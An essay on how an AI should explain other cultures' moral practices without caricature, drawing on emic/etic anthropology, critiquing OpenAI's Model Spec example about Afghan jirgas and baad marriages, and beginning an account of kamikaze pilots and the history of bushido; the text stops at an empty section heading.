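# How an AI should explain one culture's moral practices to outsiders without caricature

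## Insider and outsider accounts of a moral practice

Anthropologists and historians have long explained one society's moral practices to people outside it. The hard cases are acts that a society honoured or even demanded but that look cruel or senseless to outsiders. People now ask large language models (below, "models") about these acts, usually to find out why they were done. For example, someone who has watched a war film might ask why Japanese pilots deliberately flew their aircraft into American ships, and someone who has read a novel about India might ask why a widow would burn with her dead husband.

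A model could easily give either of two bad answers. It could say that a fanatical government had brainwashed the pilots until their own lives meant nothing to them, or that the pilots were heirs to an ancient warrior tradition in which dying for the emperor was the most beautiful thing a man could hope for. Although one answer condemns and the other romanticises, both attribute a single motive to thousands of men, and neither gives the person who asked a reason they could imagine acting on.

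The American anthropologist Clifford Geertz (1985), in *The Uses of Diversity*, complained of moral philosophers who can do nothing with other ways of living except "make them look worse than our own". He thought this only makes the world "safe for condescension". He also objected to the view of his French colleague Claude Lévi-Strauss that cultures stay creative by remaining a little deaf to one another's values. Geertz saw this as a to-each-his-own morality, which treats other people's beliefs as the ones we would have held in another place or time and inquires no further. He did not discuss romantic answers as such, but they have a similar flaw, because an answer that idealizes the pilots makes them as hard to understand as one that calls them fanatics. Geertz wrote that "foreignness does not start at the water's edge but at the skin's", and he denied that the world divides into a "we"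 whom we can understand and a "they" whom we cannot.

Both bad answers also leave unclear whose view the reader is getting. "Brainwashed" is an outsider's diagnosis. "A beautiful death" sounds like the pilots' own view, though the writer may have taken it from a film. Anthropologists distinguish emic accounts from etic ones. An emic account describes a practice in the categories and reasons that the people concerned use. An etic account uses an observer's categories, which anyone can apply to any society and test without the insiders' agreement.

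### From sounds to customs

The terms "emic" and "etic" come from linguistics. *Emic and etic* (Mostowlansky and Rota, 2020) credits them to Kenneth Pike, an American linguist who taught at the University of Michigan and also worked for the Summer Institute of Linguistics, a Christian organisation that translates the Bible into lesser-known languages. Anyone who writes down an unfamiliar language soon faces Pike's problem of deciding which audible differences matter.

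The anthropologist Marvin Harris (1976) uses the English word *paper* as an example in *History and Significance of the Emic/Etic Distinction*. Its two p's are different sounds. Speakers release the first with a small puff of breath, which they can feel with a hand in front of the mouth, and the second without one. Most English speakers never notice the difference because no two English words differ by that puff alone. In Hindi the puff can change a word's meaning, so *pal*, without it, means "moment" and *phal*, with it, means "fruit".

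A phonetic description records the puff of air after a p in both languages, using symbols that work for any language. A phonemic description records whether the puff makes a difference to speakers, so it lists two p-sounds for Hindi and one for English. To find out, the linguist swaps one sound for the other and asks a native speaker whether the word has changed.

Pike took the terms "etic" and "emic" from "phonetic" and "phonemic" and extended them to all human behaviour. In 1954 he presented them as two standpoints from which an observer can describe it. An etic researcher applies a ready-made classification that fits any society. An emic researcher studies one society at a time and looks for the distinctions that its own members treat as significant. In Pike's example, as Mostowlansky and Rota retell it, two speakers in a parliament do different things with identical statements, because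 one wants to get a bill passed and the other wants to filibuster it.

English speakers make a puff of air after the "p" in "pin" but not in "spin", yet they usually cannot state the rule they are following. Insiders may follow moral rules in the same way, so an emic account is more than a transcript of what they say about themselves. The investigator has to work it out from their judgements, and can get it wrong.

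### The shoes and the calves

Harris, who taught at Columbia University, adapted Pike's pair of terms to cultural materialism, a school he had founded that looks for the causes of customs in economy, environment and technology. He later explained Aztec human sacrifice, for example, by a shortage of meat. For this approach he needed to separate clearly what people think from what they do. He called what they do the "behavior stream," meaning all the movements that human bodies make and their effects on the surroundings.

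Harris defines an emic statement as one that rests on distinctions the actors regard as meaningful or appropriate, and an etic statement as one that rests on distinctions the community of scientific observers judges appropriate. You check an emic claim with the insiders, and if they reject something your account predicts they will accept, your account is wrong. You check an etic claim with other observers, and it can still be accepted even if it contradicts everything the insiders have told you. Harris did not consider thoughts less real than behaviour, but he thought they were a poor guide to why people behave as they do.

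Two of his examples pull in opposite directions, and anyone who explains other people's morals could use both.

During fieldwork in a small Brazilian town, Harris noticed children coming to school or to the weekly market with only one shoe on. When Harris asked, the children and their parents said that two shoes were better. Brothers and sisters were sharing a pair because the family could not afford more. An observer who hadn't asked could reasonably have inferred that the children liked going barefoot and so preferred one shoe to two, since that explanation fitted everything visible. A model that supplies a motive for people whom nobody has asked is making the same kind of guess, usually with less evidence.

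In Kerala, in southern India, the insiders' explanation did not fully account for what happened to their cattle. Harris gives the fullest account in *Emic, etic y ratio de sexos en el ganado vacuno*, a passage from the Spanish edition of his anthropology textbook. Farmers in Trivandrum district insisted that they would never deliberately shorten an animal's life, either by killing it or by starving it, and so upheld the Hindu prohibition on slaughtering cattle. Yet their male calves died at almost twice the rate of the females, and among cattle under a year old there were 67 males for every 100 females.

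Farmers in Kerala knew that male calves died more often than females. They said the males were weaker and fell ill more. When pressed, some suggested that the males ate less, and several eventually admitted that this was because the males got only a few seconds at the mother's udder. It was Harris, not the farmers, who added that Kerala has little work for draught animals and that farmers therefore get rid of the males. His emic (insider) finding is that no farmer would knowingly cut short the life of a calf, since every calf has a right to live. His etic (outsider) finding is that the herd's sex ratio follows the needs of the local economy, through what he called "bovicide".

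The strongest evidence is a comparison with the rest of India. If males were simply the weaker sex, as the farmers say, they should be weaker everywhere. But in regions with a different ecology and economy, females are scarcer, and some states have more than 200 adult oxen for every 100 cows. This is hard to reconcile with the farmers' explanation. Still, sex ratios can't establish what a farmer intended, and "bovicide" is a loaded name for an observer's category because the word itself implies killing.

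An emic account also depends on which insiders give it. Harris's farmers differed in how much they would admit, and other people in Kerala are blunter. The journalist Choudhury, writing in the Indian newspaper *The Tribune*, reports that the state has no ban on slaughter and that even devout Hindus there do not object to beef. The managing director of a state-owned meat company told him that raising male calves on costly fodder does not pay. An interviewee of The Quint, an Indian news site, says that people across India neglect male calves and let them starve where the calves have no market value. These insiders give the same explanation as the outsider. Anyone who presented the Trivandrum interviews as "what Hindus in Kerala believe about cattle" would therefore have been badly wrong, even while citing a respectable source.

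Harris also thought that an observer's record had limits. Harris describes videotapes from a New York household in which a mother tells her eight-year-old son twelve times in 34 minutes to leave the dog alone. Anyone who knows English can count the requests, but somebody would have to ask her what she meant by them. She could have put the dog in a different room at any point, so perhaps she only wanted to show disapproval.

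### Where Pike and Harris disagreed

Kenneth Pike and Marvin Harris debated insider and outsider accounts in 1988 before about 600 anthropologists at a meeting in Phoenix, Arizona. The papers appeared in 1990 as *Emics and Etics*, which Thomas Headland edited with Pike and Harris.

Pike treated the etic description as a starting point. A linguist begins with a phonetic transcription and gradually replaces it with a phonemic one, and Pike expected students of behaviour to do the same, though he granted that they would "probably never in practice" finish. Their aim was to describe the unspoken knowledge that guides people's conduct. For example, an observer who records only that several people are eating together has missed that a family is having breakfast. Harris wanted the etic description for its own sake. He thought that many social patterns arise without anyone intending them, as with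 the calves, and that insider knowledge cannot explain them.

Their dispute rested on a disagreement about the observer. According to Mostowlansky and Rota, Pike held that scholars are also shaped by their surroundings and that their supposedly universal categories are just the emic categories of a scientific community. Harris replied that, if this were so, scholars would have to give up the idea of an etic account and any hope of a science of social life. He accepted that scientists have their own categories, but thought these were special because scientists build them to compare all societies. In 1976, Harris had already found "a grain of truth" in the objection but dismissed it as a repeat of Bishop Berkeley's view that things exist only in minds.

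They never settled it. Salovesh (2000), in *Emic and etic?*, an anthropologist who had talked at length with both, concluded that there was "no way those two were ever going to agree", and blamed Harris for not understanding what linguists do. That is a partisan's verdict, though Harris himself had conceded "considerable merit" to the charge that he had failed to learn the "culture" of the people he criticised. (He added that they had failed to learn his.)

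Pike's doubt is worth keeping when we explain a moral practice, because words such as "suicide", "sacrifice" and "religion" feel neutral to people who grew up with them but come from a particular culture, as all words do. But the doubt does not undermine every outsider's claim. A sceptical farmer could check for himself that male calves in Kerala die sooner than females.

The terms "emic" and "etic" lost favor in anthropology during the 1990s and spread to other fields, where, according to Mostowlansky and Rota, they no longer have one clear definition. Many writers now mistakenly use "emic" for whatever an insider says and "etic" for whatever an outsider says. An outsider can give either kind of description, as a household on the Pacific islands of Truk shows. A married man there lived with his father, in the home of the father's mother-in-law. The anthropologist John Fischer classed the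 arrangement as patrilocal, meaning that a couple lives with the husband's father. His colleague Ward Goodenough classed it as avunculocal, meaning that a couple lives with the husband's mother's brother, even though that uncle lived somewhere else. Goodenough reasoned that the Trukese traced descent through women and so, by their own principles, could not be living patrilocally. Both men were outsiders, but Fischer's description was etic and Goodenough's was emic. In *The Insider/Outsider Debate*, the scholar of religion Sutcliffe therefore argues that emic and etic make a better research tool than the vague "insider" and "outsider", because they concern how someone builds a description, whoever that person is.

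### Winks and stolen sheep

Harris relied on what an observer can establish from outside. Geertz (1973), in *The Interpretation of Cultures*, starts from how little that can be, using an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Two boys quickly close their right eyes, one because of a twitch and the other to wink at a friend. A camera would record the same movement twice, but the winker is deliberately sending a particular message to a particular person, in a code they share and without others noticing. A third boy makes fun of the winker by closing his own right eye laboriously, perhaps with a grimace. If he is unsure of his act, he may practise in front of a mirror, and then the same movement is a rehearsal.

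In Ryle's example, "rapidly contracting his right eyelids" is a thin description that is true of every boy. A thick description explains what each boy is doing in terms of the shared code that makes one movement a wink and another a mockery of a wink. Geertz held that the anthropologist's job is to produce thick descriptions.

The mocking boy's parody also illustrates caricature. It is still recognisable as a wink, but he exaggerates a couple of its features and drops the rest, including its purpose, which was to tell a friend something. From here on, a caricature of a moral practice means a description that keeps the practice recognisable but exaggerates a few traits and leaves out variation, dissent and reasons. A caricature need not be malicious, and the admiring answer about the pilots is as much a caricature as the hostile one. Computer scientists have since tried to measure caricature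 in the writing of models. In one respect, a written caricature is worse than the boy's. His friends have seen the original wink, but someone reading about a distant people usually has not seen the practice and takes the exaggeration for part of it.

Geertz's own example, which has more at stake, is a story an informant told him in 1968 about events in the Moroccan highlands in 1912, when the French were taking control. Raiders from a tribe still in revolt robbed a Jewish trader named Cohen and killed two of his guests. Under the local system of trade pacts, Cohen could claim an indemnity, known as *'ar*, of four or five times the value of his goods. The French had abolished the system, so their captain would give him only verbal permission to collect it. Cohen and the sheikh who was his pact partner set out with a band of armed men and seized the flock of the robbers' tribe. The tribesmen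 rode up ready to fight, but when they saw who had taken the sheep, they decided to talk instead. The two sides agreed on five hundred sheep, and Cohen picked the best ones himself. When he drove them home, the French accused him of spying for the rebels, imprisoned him and took the sheep.

"Armed men stole some sheep" is a fair thin description of the seizure. Cohen, the sheikh and the robbers' own tribe saw it as a step in a procedure they all knew for collecting a debt, while the French took it as evidence of dealings with the enemy. Geertz counts three frames of interpretation, Jewish, Berber and French, so the question of what "the Moroccans" thought they were doing would have no single answer.

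Geertz writes that anthropologists describe people's lives in terms of the constructions "we imagine" those people place upon them, but the descriptions remain the anthropologists' own. Only a native makes first-order interpretations. An ethnographer's are second- or third-order, and a book based on other anthropologists' books may be fourth-order or higher. A model that knows Morocco from its training text is in that last position. When it writes "Cohen believed", it repeats somebody's interpretation of a story somebody told. Geertz also remarks that nothing is so coherent as "a paranoid's delusion or a swindler's story", so the coherence of a model's account is no reason to trust it.

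This can be taken too far. Descombes (2002), in *A confusion of tongues*, points out that Ryle and Geertz meant different things by thick description. Ryle meant a thin description with adverbs added, so that the boy contracts his eyelids *deliberately* and *as a signal*. For Geertz, the anthropologist never has a thin description to start from, only conflicting interpretations. If that were always true, an etic account would have no uninterpreted facts to build on. It seems truer of winks than of calves, because an observer can establish that a calf is dead without settling what its death means.

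### Near and distant words

A year later, Geertz (1974) put the contrast more plainly in *From the Native's Point of View*, using a distinction from the psychoanalyst Heinz Kohut. An experience-near concept is one that people would naturally use for what they and their fellows feel or think. An experience-distant concept is one that specialists use for their own purposes. "Love" is near, while "object cathexis" is distant. "Caste" is near for a Hindu, while "social stratification" is distant for nearly everybody. The difference is one of degree ("phobia" is more distant than "fear"), and neither kind is better in itself. Geertz says that an account of witchcraft using only near concepts would read as if a witch had written it, and one using only distant concepts as if a geometer had.

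A scandal over Bronislaw Malinowski's diary prompted Geertz's lecture. Malinowski's fieldwork had made him one of anthropology's founding figures, but the diary, which his widow published, showed him being rude about the people he lived among and wishing he were somewhere else. If he understood them anyway, then understanding cannot depend on a special gift for feeling what others feel. Geertz thought it comes from studying the words, images and institutions through which people present themselves to one another, and so working out "what the devil they think they are up to". This is mildly encouraging for AI models, which have plenty of words to study even if they lack fellow feeling.

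Geertz's best case is a young man in Java whose wife had suddenly died. He had raised her from childhood, and she had been the centre of his life. He greeted everyone with a set smile and apologised formally for her absence. The Javanese distinguish *batin*, the inner life of feeling, from *lair*, outward conduct. They regard these as separate realms, and a person has to make both *alus*, meaning refined or smooth. So the widower kept up his manners and also used mystical techniques to even out his emotions. "That is what you have to do," he told Geertz, "be smooth inside and out." An outsider who didn't know this might think him cold, or suppose that he was hiding his grief for the sake of appearances.

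Those few words make the smile look like something a person might strive for and find hard, rather than like indifference. A reader can see this without wanting to live that way. But if an explanation leaves out the man, his wife and the effort, all that remains is "the Javanese are a serene people", which is a flattering caricature.

### Why an explanation needs both, with labels

An outsider who asks "Why did they do that?" usually wants to know both what reasons the people had and how their society came to accept such reasons. The first question calls for an emic account, and Harris's guess about the shoes shows what happens without one. The second often calls for an etic account, because insiders may not know the answer or may have reason not to examine it too closely.

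Saying who gave an explanation matters as much as the explanation itself. The sentence "Farmers in Kerala starve male calves because they have no use for oxen" reads as a report of the farmers' motive, but the farmers in Trivandrum gave no such motive. "Male calves in Kerala die young because they are weak" presents the farmers' explanation as a fact about calves. Adding "Harris argues that" to the first sentence and "the farmers told him that" to the second makes both true, and lets the reader see that the two explanations differ and wonder why.

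Labels help with the worry that explaining a practice excuses it. Harris feared relativism and thought it led eventually to fascism. Geertz, in *Anti Anti-Relativism*, set out to destroy that fear, which he called unfounded. Whichever of them is right, the sentence "the pilot's commander told him that his death would protect his family" commits nobody to believing that it would, or that the commander had any right to ask. The reader can still judge the practice, and with more information, though that may not make judging easier. In a passage quoted in Chopra's *Geertz, Trilling and Fussell on the Transformation of the Moral Imagination*, Geertz wrote that other peoples' works of imagination can have many uses for our moral lives, but that their use "cannot be to simplify them".

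The label on an emic account has to identify whose account it is, though. "The Japanese believed" and "Hindus hold" are phrased as emic accounts, but no one could check them because they don't identify anyone to ask. Harris's farmers, the manager of the meat company and the people who eat beef in the same state are all insiders, so an AI that quotes one of them should tell the reader which.

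## A developer's written rule: OpenAI's example of the Afghan jirga

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave, includes a rule for answering questions about other people's customs. The rule comes with an example in which a user asks what a jirga is and whether people in Afghanistan still use them. The document gives one answer that OpenAI approves of and one that it rejects.

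A jirga is a council that settles disputes among the Pashtuns, who live on both sides of the border between Afghanistan and Pakistan. Some jirgas have ended blood feuds by giving a girl in marriage to a murdered man's family, and a model that explains the institution has to decide how to address that practice.

### What OpenAI asks for

The rule is headed "Assume an objective point of view". On a contested moral question, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, the model should describe laws, social norms and "varying cultural perspectives" without taking a stance. OpenAI makes an exception for fundamental human rights violations. If asked "Is genocide justified?" or "Should slavery be legal?", for example, the model should clearly state that these things are wrong.

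A separate sentence says that a model presenting "less mainstream cultural, religious, or political traditions or institutions" should give proper cultural context and represent the group with respect. The phrase "less mainstream" is a little odd, because a jirga is mainstream in the Pashtun hills. The category is an outsider's, and OpenAI doesn't label it as one. The requirement to respect "the group" is also a little odd, because it is easy to meet only if the group's members agree about their own traditions.

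Some of the surrounding rules are more useful here. The model should avoid subjective terms unless it is quoting or citing somebody, which comes close to asking it to label each judgement. It should give the best arguments for each position, with space in proportion to how widely the position is accepted and how well the evidence supports it. It must not steer people towards its own agenda, and OpenAI counts "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints" as steering. It also must not avoid a subject merely because it is controversial.

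Users and developers can turn off the objectivity rule by asking, so a campaign group could build a chatbot that argues against jirgas. But in ChatGPT, OpenAI does not want outside developers to add biases that would keep users from forming an informed opinion.

This is the wording of 27 October 2025, and OpenAI has revised the document since. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the December 2025 edition added principles for teenage users, and the August 2026 edition clarified how a model should handle false or unsupported premises, which matters for questions like "Why do Afghans sell their daughters?" The notes list no change to the objectivity rule in either edition, though both included small edits.

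The rewrite of 29 October 2026 was much larger. OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganised the document around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care, and reports a new default on following relevant social norms. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reported that objectivity is still the default, and the model may still take a side when asked. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two texts and found them "philosophically and practically similar". So the general rule has survived, but the jirga answers and the sentence about cultural context come from the 2025 edition, and anyone who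 wants to hold OpenAI to their exact words should check them against the newer one.

A written rule is also evidence only of what a developer wants. Developers promise that their models will follow such rules, but *SpecEval* (2025), a study of model compliance, reports significant gaps. In October 2026, OpenAI again acknowledged that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

### The two answers

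The approved answer has three sentences. The first defines the jirga as a "traditional council of elders" in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan that settles quarrels and other local business by customary law, with the word "Pashtunwali" in brackets. This answers the user's question and adds Pakistan, which the user hadn't mentioned. But the word "Pashtun" never appears by itself in the answer, so someone who doesn't know that Pashtunwali is the Pashtun code of honour, hospitality and revenge could conclude that all Afghans live under it.

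The second sentence explains the appeal of jirgas, which offer "locally trusted, culturally rooted decisions", especially where formal courts are hard to reach. This sentence helps an outsider most, because nearly everybody can imagine wanting a nearby judge they trust. It doesn't identify who trusts the jirga, though.

According to the answer's third sentence, critics have objected that some rulings conflict with a country's own laws or with international human rights standards, "yet jirgas remain important to many communities" because they keep up tradition and hold people together. A reader doesn't learn what the rulings were or who objected. The answer addresses the user's second question, whether people still use jirgas, only indirectly, through the word "remain".

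The rejected answer, which is shorter, calls a jirga a tribal council in Afghanistan and adds that people still use them, "but they should likely be supplanted by modern courts". OpenAI comments that this is judgmental and shows no cultural respect. That is fair, but a worse fault is that the answer doesn't explain why a reasonable person would take a dispute to a jirga. The contrast between "tribal" and "modern" suggests that people who do so are behind the times. The advice is also strange because the Taliban have run Afghanistan's courts since August 2021, and those are probably not the courts its imagined writer meant.

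The pair is less instructive than it seems, because the two answers differ in length, information and tone as well as verdict. A model could learn from them to recommend nothing, or merely to write more and sound warmer. Mowshowitz complains that many of the examples OpenAI added in 2026 have overdetermined answers and so don't show what to do in difficult cases. The older jirga example has the same weakness. OpenAI could have set a harder test by comparing the approved answer with one that was equally well informed and mentioned the girls.

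### Accurate or only polite?

The Norwegian anthropologist Fredrik Barth, who did fieldwork in the Swat valley of northern Pakistan in the 1950s, gave a more complicated account of the jirga than the phrase "council of elders", which suggests that men are admitted for their age. In *Pathan Identity and Its Maintenance* (1969) he described it as a meeting of equals. The men sit in a circle on the ground, nobody presides, and they talk until no one opposes the decision. But in *Political Leadership among Swat Pathans* (1959) he had reported that in Swat only landowning Pashtuns had a voice in such assemblies, though tenants and craftsmen together far outnumbered them.

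Swat was not typical of all Pashtun areas. In *Pukhtun Economy and Society* (1980), the Pakistani anthropologist Akbar Ahmed distinguished the poorer hill tribes, where people live by *nang* (honour) and an ordinary man expects a hearing, from the irrigated plains, where people live under *qalang* (rents and taxes) and landlords dominate. Pashtun tribes also have their own *narkh*, customary tariffs of compensation, so the same injury can require different compensation in neighbouring districts. Other Afghan peoples also have councils, which they more often call *shuras*.

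The word "traditional" also needs qualification. Under the Frontier Crimes Regulation of 1901, a British officer could send a case to a jirga whose members he had picked. Pakistan kept that system in its tribal areas until 2018. Pashtuns there distinguished the government's jirga from the people's jirga. If an AI treats every jirga as an expression of local culture, it attributes some of the officer's decisions to that culture.

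The largest omission is women. They seldom sit in a local jirga, and a male relative normally speaks for them. (Women did sit as delegates in the national assemblies, or *loya jirgas*, that Afghanistan held in 2002 and 2003.) In a settlement, a killer's family may also compensate the victim's family by giving them a girl in marriage, a practice that Afghans call *baad* and Pashtuns in Pakistan call *swara*. Its defenders reason that the marriage turns enemies into relatives, and that men will not go on killing the uncles of their own children. That motive is understandable, and an outsider needs to hear it. But a 2010 report on harmful traditional practices by the United Nations mission in Afghanistan described girls whose new families abused them in revenge for the killing.

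Pashtuns disagree among themselves about these practices. Samar Minallah, a Pashtun anthropologist and film-maker, campaigned against swara in the early 2000s, and Pakistan soon made it a crime. In 2013 Tabassum Adnan founded a women's jirga in Swat after the men's council turned her away. In *Building a Post-War Justice System in Afghanistan* (2004), the Afghan criminologist Ali Wardak valued jirgas as a quick and trusted way to restore peace and wanted the state to work with them, but objected to baad and to the exclusion of women. Muslim scholars have condemned baad as contrary to Islam. Even the Taliban's leader issued a decree in December 2021 that forbids giving a woman away to settle a feud.

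The approved answer's third sentence places national law and international standards on one side and "communities" on the other, as if the objections came from outside and the loyalty from within. This is a more serious flaw than any missing detail, because several of the sharpest critics are insiders, and some of the jirga's defenders, like Wardak, also criticize it.

The answer is mostly accurate, and its positive claims are well supported. In surveys by the Asia Foundation under the former republic, Afghans regularly rated jirgas and shuras as fairer and quicker than state courts, and many people avoided the courts because of bribes as well as distance. But the answer is politely vague where a clear statement would have been uncomfortable. OpenAI rejects this elsewhere in the Spec, in an example about Tiananmen Square, where the unacceptable answer praises the square as a symbol of unity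 and leaves out the massacre. The jirga answer is not nearly as bad, since it at least mentions criticism.

Lack of space is no excuse either. The approved answer has 73 words, and this one has 72:

"A jirga is a council, almost always of men, that settles disputes among Pashtuns in Afghanistan and Pakistan. Many Pashtuns prefer it to the courts because it is quicker and cheaper and tries to end a feud, not just punish someone. Some jirgas have settled killings by giving a girl in marriage to the victim's family, a practice that many Pashtuns, including religious scholars, condemn."

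The answer contains no verdict from the model and is probably still respectful enough for OpenAI's purposes. Somebody could reasonably object that it gives baad too much prominence, since most jirgas deal with land, water, debts and quarrels. A longer answer should explain how ordinary most cases are.

### When a tradition is also a violation

OpenAI asks for context and respect in one sentence and for plain condemnation in another, without explaining what to do when both apply. The conflict is partly resolved by the fact that the two questions that call for condemnation, about genocide and slavery, are moral questions, while the jirga question is factual. A model could therefore explain baad without judging it when someone asks how it works, and say that it is wrong when someone asks whether it is.

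It also helps to separate an institution from its rulings. An AI can describe the jirga as a traditional council and a forced marriage it orders as a human rights violation without judging the whole institution, just as one can condemn a court's ruling without condemning the court. Pakistan's Supreme Court did something similar in 2019, when it held that jirgas may not act as courts but may mediate between people who freely agree to it. This separation isn't always possible, because in some practices, such as widow burning, the harm is the practice itself.

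The Spec does not refer the model to any treaty, court or list to establish what counts as a fundamental violation, so in practice the model decides in each conversation, based on its training. International law is the obvious standard to use, and for baad it gives a fairly clear answer. A 1956 United Nations convention lists, among practices similar to slavery, giving a woman in marriage in return for payment when she has no right to refuse. Baad comes very close to that, and slavery is one of OpenAI's own examples of a fundamental violation. Even a treaty would be of limited help with historical practices, because it shows how people judge an act now rather than how they judged it at the time.

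OpenAI wrote in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it wants AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape", rather than AI controlled by a few. In 2025, more than a thousand people around the world ranked model answers to value-laden questions for its Collective Alignment project, which OpenAI credits with several improvements to the September 2025 edition of the Model Spec. Such rankings show which answer people prefer, but they can't establish whether it is true of Pashtuns. A panel that knew nothing about jirgas might well have chosen the polite version.

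Another tension appears in the Spec a few lines below the jirga example. OpenAI wants straightforward answers where there is no moral ambiguity, without "false neutrality", but also without "blanket condemnation" or any attempt to persuade. An AI can satisfy both demands by saying once that something is wrong and then stopping. This takes some tact, and the nearby examples, including one about whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, don't show how to do it.

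### Explaining, excusing and endorsing

Explaining a practice means saying why people did it and how it came about. Excusing someone means saying they deserve less blame than the act would normally bring, perhaps because they had no alternative or could not have known better. Endorsing a practice means saying it was good, or that people should continue it.

Suppose an elder agrees to a baad marriage. "He expected more killings if the families did not become kin" explains his decision. "He had no other way to stop the killings" begins to excuse him, and it may be false, since he could have demanded money or land. "Baad is a sensible way to keep the peace" endorses the practice. A writer can move from explanation to endorsement without noticing, usually by dropping the words that attribute the belief to the elder.

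Explaining an act is harder to separate from excusing it than from endorsing it. If the elder really was powerless, reporting that gives readers a reason to blame him less, whatever the writer intended. That is no reason to leave it out, because blame ought to depend on the facts, and hiding facts for fear that readers might become more lenient would be dishonest.

There is a decent case that the model should add a moral verdict even when nobody asked for one. Readers can take silence for acceptance, especially when the model describes a forced marriage in the same calm tone as a marriage feast. One of the people asking may be a girl whose family is about to give her away, and a balanced paragraph about social cohesion would be a poor reply to her. A model that calls slavery wrong when asked but describes something close to slavery without comment may also look evasive.

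The case against seems better in most conversations, because a reader who asks why may get a sermon instead of an explanation.

A person who asks how jirgas work has usually not asked whether forced marriage is bad, and probably already knows that it is. A moral verdict takes up space needed to explain the reasons behind the practice, and a model's disapproval is not evidence about Pashtuns. Because one model talks to many millions of people, its unrequested opinions could also narrow the range of judgements that people reach for themselves.

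Most of OpenAI's own examples are consistent with this. When a user asks whether it is okay to celebrate Independence Day, the Spec rejects a reply that urges critical reflection on the nation's history. When a user requests an argument that Stalin was a good leader, the approved reply supplies one but also states that his regime was responsible for the deaths of millions. The second reply is a good pattern for explanations because it states the harm as a fact, and readers can see the implications without help.

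For the jirga, this means saying what happens to the girls and which Pashtuns object, and leaving out the closing sentence of disapproval. If the user then asks whether baad is wrong, the model should say yes. If the user turns out to be one of the girls, or her brother, the model should stop explaining the custom and say who could help her.

OpenAI's rule on self-harm also applies to questions about honoured deaths. The Spec lists self-harm instructions among the harmful things a user might request. According to its release notes, OpenAI extended the section on self-harm in October 2025 to cover signs of delusion and mania, with examples in which the model acknowledges a person's feelings without reinforcing harmful ideas. For teenagers, the December 2025 edition also rules out role-play involving self-harm.

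A model may still explain why people in another society chose to die, and OpenAI's rule against avoiding sensitive subjects suggests that it should. But an explanation that helps a student understand such a death could also make it attractive to someone in despair. The model can give the dead person's reasons, labeled as that person's, along with the doubts of people who were there. It should leave out details of method that the explanation doesn't need. If the person asking seems to be talking about their own life, the model should respond to that before discussing the history.

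## Japan's kamikaze pilots and the samurai code

In October 1944, as American forces landed in the Philippines, the Japanese navy began sending pilots to crash their aircraft into enemy ships, and the army soon did the same. The Japanese called the units that flew these attacks *tokkōtai*, or Special Attack Force. "Kamikaze", meaning "divine wind", comes from the name of the navy's first units, but English speakers use it for all the pilots.

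Historians have revised two popular claims about the kamikaze pilots, that the samurai code which taught them to die for the emperor was ancient and that these several thousand men died gladly. The claims are more independent than they seem, because people can be moved by a recent code, and a man who believes in an old one may still not want to die.

### How old is the code?

The code's usual name is bushido, "the way of the warrior". In *Bushido*, the historian Oleg Benesch (2011) looked for the word in the most comprehensive collection of writings about the samurai, which two Japanese scholars edited in 1942. It contains 118 texts from before 1868, when a new government under the Meiji emperor replaced the shoguns, the country's military rulers. Only 13 of these texts use the word, and only four use it regularly. One of the editors, Inoue Tetsujirō, was the leading promoter of bushido in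 Japan, so he had every reason to include texts that mentioned it.

Samurai who wrote about proper conduct had other names for it, such as *budō* ("the martial way") and "the way of the bow and arrow". Modern translators often translate all of these as "bushido". One old handbook, for example, has *budō* in its title, but the title on the cover of a 1999 English translation is *Bushido Shoshinshu*. A model that had read the translations and not the originals could reasonably conclude that samurai used the word "bushido" constantly.

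The Japanese historian Kasaya Kazuhiko disagrees, and thinks the word was commonly understood until the middle of the eighteenth century and then fell out of use. Benesch replies that it becomes more frequent in the later texts, and that it never occurs in several of the period's most popular novels and plays about samurai. Neither of them can know how often samurai used the word in speech.

Samurai could have lived by a code without having a word for it, so what they did and wrote is better evidence than the missing word. In *The Way of Which Warriors?* (2018), Karl Friday, a historian of medieval Japan, finds little sign of selfless loyalty from the tenth century to the late sixteenth, when samurai did most of their fighting. Warriors served a lord for as long as it benefited them, and in nearly every major battle somebody important changed sides.

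They also admired cunning. An eleventh-century portrait of the greatest warrior in the land lists ambushes among his skills. The audience of one old tale thought the warrior Taira Koremochi a hero. In the tale, enemies set fire to his house at night, and he escapes in a serving woman's robe and hides among the reeds in a stream. He then catches his attackers drunk and destroys them.

Friday doesn't claim that these men lacked honour. Koremochi refuses to flee into the mountains because people would remember him as a man who ran away, and warriors in other accounts choose to die for their reputations. But they are protecting their own names and their families', which is quite different from dying because a ruler requires it.

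Most writing about how samurai ought to behave dates from the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, when Japan was at peace and most samurai had become salaried officials. The writers were trying to work out what a warrior was for in peacetime, and they disagreed about the most famous case of the age. In 1701 a lord named Asano attacked an official named Kira with a sword inside the shogun's castle, and the government ordered Asano to kill himself. Nearly two years later, 47 of Asano's former retainers killed Kira in revenge, gave themselves up and received the same sentence.

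Films and plays treat the 47 ronin as models of samurai loyalty. Some leading scholars of the day condemned them for putting their feelings above the law, while others praised their pure motives. The samurai Yamamoto Tsunetomo objected that they had been too calculating, because Kira could have died of illness while they waited.

Yamamoto also said that the way of the warrior is to die, which is the line of his that comes closest to the popular account. According to *The Historical Foundations of Bushido* (Friday, 2001), officers used it to inspire kamikaze pilots. Yamamoto was a middle-ranking official who had never been to war. When his lord died in 1700, he wanted to follow him in death, but the law forbade it, so he retired to a hut in the mountains and told young visitors what was wrong with the samurai of the day. One of them wrote the talks down as *Hagakure* ("hidden among the leaves").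 Hardly anyone outside the domain read the book until modern times, when it became very popular with officers of the imperial army.

An officer who quoted Yamamoto in 1945 was quoting a real samurai, but one whose loyalty was to a particular lord, not the emperor. Friday compares that loyalty to a kind of love. Yamamoto also thought his code set samurai apart from townsmen and peasants, so Friday thinks he would have been appalled by the idea that it belonged to every Japanese conscript.

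### Victorian gentlemen and imperial soldiers

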